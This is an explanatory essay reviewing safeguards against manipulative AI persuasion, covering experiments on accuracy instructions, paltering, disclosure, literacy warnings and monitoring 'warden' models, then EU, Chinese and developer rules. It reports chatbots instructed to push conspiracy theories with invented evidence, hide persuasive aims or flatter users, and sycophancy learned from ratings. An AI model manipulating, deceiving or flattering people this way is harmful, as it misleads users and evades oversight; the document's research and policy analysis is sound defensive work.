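A smaller change of mind doesn't show that a safeguard works. If Dana ignored everything her assistant said, it couldn't manipulate her, but it couldn't tell her about the pension terms either. A good safeguard has discrimination, meaning that it reduces misleading influence more than it reduces the influence of good arguments. If $m$ is the share of misleading influence that the safeguard removes and $g$ is the share of good arguments' influence that it removes, then

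$$\text{discrimination} = m - g$$

Suppose a misleading argument and a good one would each move people by 10 points. A safeguard that cuts both shifts to 5 points has a discrimination of zero, because it only makes people equally distrustful of both arguments. A safeguard that cuts the misleading argument's shift to 5 points and the good argument's shift to 9 has a discrimination of 0.4.

To measure this, researchers need to test both kinds of argument, with and without the safeguard. Most experiments use only a chatbot with a harmful or one-sided aim, so they can't estimate both $m$ and $g$.

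### Instructing the model to be accurate

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A random half then talked to a model that argued for the theory, and the rest talked to one that argued against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for them is a reasonable stand-in for misleading influence.

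In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other, they required accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Could it invent evidence? | Change in belief, arguing for | False claims, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | Yes | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | Yes | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
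| Standard GPT-4o | No | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | +23.2 | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | +16.1 | 88.6% | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | +20.9 | 82.1% | −18.5 |

For standard GPT-4o, the accuracy instruction removed about 62% of the shift towards conspiracy theories and 15% of the shift away from them, a discrimination of about 0.47. The 15% could easily be due to chance. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would be, because the groups were recruited separately and the researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis of the accuracy experiment.

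Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, even with permission to invent evidence. Of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it tried to in only 21.4%, argued against the theory in 62.5% and explicitly declined in 15.6%. Participants' belief fell by 14 points on average. These results show that a developer can make a capable model resist such instructions, though the other three developers' models mostly complied. Costello and colleagues don't present their own accuracy instruction as a defence against determined misuse,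 since whoever writes a model's instructions can also remove it.

### Misleading with true statements

Standard GPT-4o could mislead people with few falsehoods. When it was allowed to lie, it still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call using true statements to create a false impression "paltering".

Paltering works because a listener's conclusion depends on the facts a speaker leaves out as well as those they mention. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on whether the new job would suit Dana, five for and five against. She starts out 50% confident that it would, and each fact doubles or halves her odds, so hearing all ten would leave her at 50%. If the assistant mentions only the five in favour, her odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%, even though a fact-checker would find no errors in its answer.

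Dana reaches 97% only if she treats the five facts as a fair sample. If she knew that the assistant was trying to get her to accept, she would expect it to find five favourable facts about almost any job, and she could discount them. Telling people about a system's aim may therefore help even when its claims are all true and checking them would not help.

### Correcting the claims afterwards

After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants read that the AI might have given them false information. They then talked to another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

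In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard arguments against their theory also had a corrective conversation, which did not undo the earlier reduction in their belief. Correction was therefore very selective in these conditions. But it came immediately, the correcting model could read the first model's instructions, and participants gave their last rating straight afterwards. Dana might not find out for months that her assistant had misled her, and if it had only left things out, a correction that targets false claims would have little to rebut.

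### Disclosing the chatbot's aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that goal. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label saying the chatbot was an AI, the kind of notice EU law now requires. A third saw the same label, a statement that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and the instructions themselves.

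Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the statement of intent. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. Even without one, 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI.

The statement of intent roughly halved the effect, but the experiment can't show whether it reduced the influence of weak arguments more than strong ones. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims accurate, so people were mostly giving less weight to true statements. Some of this discounting may have been sensible, because the chatbot presented one side and concealed its aim. Participants who saw the statement reported looking for more flaws in the arguments and wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice, so they hadn't just stopped listening. A better test would give the same notice to people hearing a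 strong case and people hearing a weak one, then compare how much it reduced the effect in each group.

The topic may also matter, since a similar notice made no clear difference in *Just the Facts*, where an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Perhaps people discount a persuader less when the evidence strongly supports its position, which would be a form of discrimination between well-supported and poorly supported claims. But the two experiments differed in many other ways.

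Disclosure can also happen during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that tagged manipulative replies and let users see the tactic and hidden incentive behind each. Among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful aim, those with the interface moved 78% less towards that aim than those without it. The experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it measured $m$ but not $g$.

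The interface also based its warnings on a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, which an ordinary user's software would not have. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, their classifier barely agreed with two human labellers (Cohen's kappa of 0.01 to 0.11), who agreed only moderately with each other.

A company can disclose only what it knows. It can publish an instruction to favour an employer, but if the assistant learned to flatter Dana because flattery earned good ratings, there may be no instruction to publish, and the company could honestly say it had no persuasive aim. OpenAI didn't set out to make GPT-4o sycophantic, so users couldn't have learned of the problem from a statement of its intentions before the April 2025 update. A notice that an assistant has no hidden aim could even make users less careful about this kind of influence.

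Companies may also misreport what they do know, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and auditable. An honest notice may still be too weak if it is vague. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier shopping experiment in which explicit "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of a chatbot's product promotion.

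### Preparing people in advance

A general warning doesn't require anyone to know what a particular system is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

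Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). This was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't moved people far to begin with. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference, so a reminder that a chatbot may be one-sided could be enough.

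The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI (a fall of 0.8 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). This is encouraging, because Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so a warning that reduced trust might weaken good arguments too. But trust is only indirect evidence of whether the warning weakens bad arguments without weakening good ones. Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning against beneficial persuasion, and they say future work should.

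The experiments do not show how long the protection lasts, either. Participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their views just after it, with no later follow-up. The chatbot also argued against everyone who began with a clear opinion. The warning may therefore be less effective against a sycophantic assistant, whose users have less reason to look for flaws in what it says.

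General warnings don't always work. They made no difference in the 2026 co-writing study, perhaps because a suggested phrase contains no argument for a warned person to resist.

Longer training is another option. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a roughly 15-minute role-playing exercise, based on how developers train language models, made people less susceptible to persuasive AI. It also improved their AI literacy, but neither that improvement nor any change in trust explained why they were less susceptible. A general fall in susceptibility could mean that people became more discerning or just harder to persuade of anything.

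### A second system that watches the first

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination more directly. They gave some of their 120 participants a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and privately advised the user if it detected signs of manipulation. The warden couldn't block messages or read the first model's hidden instructions.

Each participant made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of them, chosen at random, the adviser secretly pushed a particular choice, usually a poor one. In the other two, it honestly tried to help. The warden cut the success rate of the adviser with a hidden aim from 65.4% to 30.4%, and that of the honest adviser by 8.6 percentage points.

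The warden could therefore tell manipulation from honest advice, but less well for some decisions than others. In the hiring task, it often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering, and its protection against the secret adviser wasn't statistically significant. In the investment task, it sometimes treated honest advice to seek the best average return as manipulation. False alarms probably did less harm when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, because users typically offered to share particular files instead.

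Even this much discrimination may not be enough if manipulation is rare. If a share $p$ of advisers are manipulative and every decision matters equally, the warden prevents more bad outcomes than it causes only if

$$35.0\,p > 8.6\,(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 20%. In the experiment, it was 50%. If 1 in 100 advisers were manipulative, a warden watching 10,000 decisions would stop about 35 successful manipulations and spoil about 850 pieces of good advice. It could still be worthwhile if manipulation did much more damage than a missed good suggestion, or if it stepped in only when it was very confident.

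Poonsiriwong and colleagues presented their monitor as an animated dog that barked at suspicious messages. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot instructed to flatter them, favour a brand or use other manipulative tactics at set points. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the dog, and 53.7% when it gave warnings they could dismiss. For example, the share who chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative fell from 50% to 13%.

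Participants almost never marked a message as manipulative, with or without the warnings. A warning can apparently change what people do without making them better at identifying manipulation.

In the group with dismissable warnings, the dog's classifier flagged about 4 of the 18 ordinary messages and missed about 1 of the 10 manipulative ones. The main result counts only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show how many good suggestions the false alarms led people to reject.

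A second system also needs to be free of the bias it is meant to detect. Wachowiak and colleagues used Google's Gemini models for both the adviser and the warden. The warden still helped, probably because only the adviser had the hidden goal. If both models had learned the same bias in training, the warden might not have flagged it.

### Asking first, arguing the other side and waiting

An assistant could ask for Dana's view before giving its own, so that she forms one without its influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe earlier work in which people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendation automatically if they had to commit to a judgement before seeing it. That evidence comes from single decisions rather than long conversations. They also cite an experiment on psychiatric risk assessment with 373 participants, in which three measures meant to make people think for themselves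 didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations.

Their own experiment tested a related measure. One group had to write a reply to each of the dog's warnings before continuing, and followed 63% of the manipulative recommendations. This rate wasn't significantly different from the rates in the groups that had no dog or could dismiss its warnings. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it provides no evidence that requiring replies helps.

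Asking Dana for her view first could also backfire, because a sycophantic assistant could tailor its advice to match. The product could avoid this by withholding her answer from the model until it had advised her. She might also become attached to her first answer and resist good advice as much as bad.

In principle, giving the strongest opposing case should help distinguish confidence that comes from selective reporting from confidence that the evidence supports. In the example with five facts on each side, adding the five unfavourable ones would lower Dana's confidence from 97% to 50%. If eight facts favoured the job and two opposed it, adding the two would lower her confidence only from 99.6% to 98.5%. But an assistant that always gave both sides equal space might report two facts for and two against, which would leave her at 50% even though the evidence strongly favoured the job.

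None of the experiments above had an assistant add the strongest opposing case to its own advice. The nearest evidence comes from the corrective conversations about conspiracy theories and from the small Dutch study of challenging facilitators. An assistant that favours the employer might also choose weak objections, so having a different system or a person who disagrees make the opposing case would be safer.

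These experiments didn't test a delay before an important choice either. Waiting would probably weaken the effect of a persuasive conversation, but people also forget good arguments. A delay would weaken manipulation more than good arguments only if Dana used it to learn something, for example by checking the rent figures, calling her parents or asking the employer whether the deadline was real. If it was real, she could lose the job because of a compulsory wait.

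## Limits set by law and by AI developers

A company can sell Dana an assistant without a warden or a waiting period. The law and AI developers' own rules determine whether the company has to limit the assistant's influence. Some of these rules forbid certain ways of influencing people, and others forbid or measure certain results. The EU's ban on manipulation applies only when both the method and the result are bad, so it covers less than one might expect.

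### The EU's ban, element by element

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques.

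Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
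4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique. Most of the detail comes from the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which don't bind the courts. In the Commission's view, a technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, provided they can't control or resist its effect. Guilt trips could therefore qualify.

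The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover a system that learned them from its training data, or learned to use them to game human feedback, whatever its developer intended. But the Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the developer took appropriate preventive measures. It's unclear what counts as incidental. Flattery that a model learned because users rewarded it is unintended, but it's less accidental than a single odd reply.

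For the third condition, the European Commission borrows from consumer law. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the technique was likely to change it. The authority normally considers the average member of the group affected, but it can consider a particular person if the manipulation was highly personalised. EU case law also accepts that accurate information can mislead because of how it is presented. An assistant that told Dana only the facts that favoured the job could therefore meet this condition.

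Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its severity, duration and reversibility matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people affected. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it, though many philosophers would still call the chatbot manipulative.

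Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because the European Commission assumes that these groups are already less able to protect themselves. Temporary unemployment can count as a specific situation, but loneliness can't because anyone may experience it. Exploiting someone's loneliness could still break Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't protect Dana, who has a job, but it might protect someone who asked the same assistant for advice a week after being laid off.

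An authority must establish a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The company can reply that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen the harm, or that it took suitable steps to prevent it. The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 7% of that turnover. Because these are the Act's highest fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

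### Dana's year under Article 5

Suppose that over a year of conversations, the assistant's flattery leads Dana to care more about status. She takes the job and is content, and nobody can measure any significant harm.

The first condition clearly holds, since a company put the assistant on the market. The second may hold too. The assistant learned to flatter because flattery earned good ratings, which is close to the Commission's example of gamed feedback. The Commission's account of subliminal techniques also covers influence on how people form their values, if they are unaware of the influence.

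The third condition is harder to meet. Until Dana acts on her new concern for status, there may be no distorted behaviour to cite. Once she accepts the job, an authority would have to argue that the flattery impaired her ability to decide and was likely to lead someone like her to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It would help the authority's case that the European Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as this kind of impairment. The authority could also cite experiments with other users, but researchers have studied single conversations much more often than a year of them.

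The case does not meet the fourth condition, which is significant harm. Dana earns more and says she is happy. She sees less of her parents, but that is an ordinary consequence of moving and would be hard to classify as psychological harm. The European Commission states that manipulative systems are in principle outside the ban if they aren't reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The ban would probably not cover a slight shift in the values of ten million people, even if the shift mattered a great deal to their society, because the Commission says that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". The Commission does tell authorities to consider cumulative effects, and it notes that psychological harm may build up over time before anyone notices. Its example is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour.

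Other EU laws don't require significant harm. Consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision about a transaction. It could apply if the assistant used guilt to get Dana to renew her subscription, but it is much less suited to a change in what she wants from life.

### Whether the Act neglects preferences

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised an earlier draft of the Act for protecting only behaviour. They pointed out that a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, when the connection would be hard to trace. They proposed that the Act also ban purposeful and material distortion of preferences.

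Franklin and colleagues were writing about the Parliament's draft of June 2023. The final Article 5(1)(a) still refers to "materially distorting the behaviour" of people and doesn't mention preferences, so their criticism still applies. The draft had also protected people from systems that exploited their "known or predicted personality traits". Franklin and colleagues wanted to extend this to a person's whole psychological profile, but the final Article 5(1)(b) leaves personality out.

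The guidelines partly address the criticism. They count influence on values, opinions and beliefs as part of how manipulation works. They also cover later harm if it is reasonably likely. They treat a decision as informed only if the person understands, among other things, how the AI system might be affecting their behaviour, as Franklin and colleagues had recommended. But changing someone's values still breaks the law only if it leads to distorted behaviour and significant harm, or is likely to.

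Adding the word "preferences" would not have helped Dana much, because her case would still fail for lack of significant harm. If lawmakers also dropped that requirement, an authority would have to separate manipulated changes in people's values from legitimate ones, and it would face the same difficulties philosophers do. It would also have to do this for advertisers, tutors and music services. Lawmakers may have had good reason to avoid that, but as a result the Act gives little protection against a slow change in values that leaves people content.

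### The code of practice

In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign can use the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements for such models, while others must show this another way. For the most capable models, the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer must evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

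Akbulut and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, say that both the code and Article 5 define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This understates the role of process in Article 5, which also requires that the system use a prohibited technique. The description fits the code better, because the code mostly addresses large-scale damage that a model's persuasive abilities could make possible.

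The researchers give two reasons for measuring process as well as outcomes. Before release, a developer can observe what a model says more reliably than what will happen to its users. And if manipulative tactics predicted harmful outcomes, a developer could use them to estimate a model's effects in advance, though in the researchers' own experiments the tactics didn't consistently predict harm. The researchers set their threshold for outcomes below significant harm because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, and because low-level harm to individuals might add up to a large harm across a society. Article 5, as the European Commission reads it, would mostly not cover that kind of harm.

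### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. The draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 would have forbidden providers to lead users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". It would also have forbidden them to design products with the aim of replacing people's social contacts, controlling their psychology or making them dependent.

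These provisions focus more on process than Article 5 does. As drafted, they didn't require an authority to show significant harm, so an AI companion designed to make people dependent would have violated them even if its users were content. The draft also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required services with a million registered users to carry out a security assessment and submit it to the authorities.

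A drawback of this approach is that it gives officials a lot of discretion to judge which decisions are unreasonable. The same draft also banned content that endangered national security or spread rumours. A government that can punish companies for leading people to unreasonable conclusions could use that power to protect itself as well as users.

### Developers' thresholds

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Because this definition depends on outcomes, a model could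 use guilt trips often and still stay below the level if they didn't work.

The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the level. The methods behind that result come from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. An odds ratio from choices about invented supplements or hypothetical savings doesn't convert into an amount of harm "on a severe scale", so the company has to judge for itself whether a model has reached the level. The first published results covered only how often people changed their minds, and the researchers added the counts of manipulative cues later.

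OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risks, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm to be either sudden or impossible to remedy. The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules on how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

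This decision has some merit, because experiments show that most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, and a framework for catastrophes may not be the best place to deal with flattery. Critics still thought it was a mistake. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune that downgrading the risk made little sense when language models were becoming more persuasive. The design of the criteria also makes slow influence hard to include, because a change in values over several years isn't sudden, and nobody can show that it can't be remedied until it is too late to prevent.

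### Developers' rules for model behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

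Both documents apply to how an AI influences someone, whether or not harm results, so they cover cases that Article 5 doesn't. For example, if Dana's assistant left her parents out of its answer to get her to accept the job, that would be selective emphasis under OpenAI's rule even if she loved the job.

The European Commission also uses openness to separate persuasion from manipulation, but it expects a persuasive system to actually explain its objectives and how it works, so that people can evaluate what it tells them. Anthropic's test only requires Claude to be willing to disclose its influence. The Commission even accepts subliminal techniques for learning a language if the system is open about them and users freely consent.

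Suppose Dana's assistant lists the salary first because the new employer is paying for that position. The assistant would fail Anthropic's test if it would rather she didn't know about the payment. Under the Commission's account, it would fail unless it told her. Under OpenAI's rule, the result depends partly on whether the employer's agenda counts as the assistant's own.

A disclosure test works less well when the influence is open or the system doesn't recognise it. Guilt-tripping is open, so a ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses, like the one in Anthropic's constitution, has to cover it. Flattery that a model learned from ratings is harder to address. The model that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on user feedback nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A model like that could pass the test sincerely because it wouldn't identify its influence as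 something to hide.

There is also no outside penalty if a model breaks these rules. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI itself decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and withdrew the update.

### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can test some of these rules by talking to public chatbots, but the rest of the evidence is inside the companies. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers can seldom study the effects of a working recommender system without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the results might embarrass them.

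| Limit | What outsiders can check | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | The system's messages, and their effects in experiments | Hidden instructions, effects on real users, preventive measures |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Whether the published experiments give the same results when repeated | How the company decides that a result is too high |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour rules | Whether answers change with the user or an added sponsor | What training rewarded, and what other companies tell the model to do |

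The behaviour rules are probably the easiest to test. Paired tests reveal selective emphasis, and a researcher can run them with the same access as a customer. But an outsider who found it could not make the company change anything. Under the law, an authority can impose a large fine but has to prove much more.

Authorities can also obtain evidence that researchers can't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, puts the AI Office in sole charge of supervising most assistants whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all fit this description. If a careers website built Dana's assistant on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise it.

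The AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain how it works, keep relevant data and let inspectors into its offices. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. In Dana's case, it could ask for the assistant's hidden instructions, the signals used in training and the company's own tests on users. If a company refuses, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

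Dana can start the process herself, because the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to an authority. The AI Office can act on a complaint, but the regulation gives it a deadline only for requests from national authorities, which it must answer within four months. It has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach those years start when the breach ends, which suits slow influence fairly well. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and any company promises it makes binding, though the full evidence may remain confidential.

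There is very little enforcement by which to judge these rules. No authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities responsible, and the European Union acknowledges that some were late in setting up supervision of the Act. The AI Office has had its new powers for only a few months. The same regulation added two bans to Article 5, which take effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Investigators can examine such material directly, but a manipulation case would depend on showing what someone would have decided without the manipulation.
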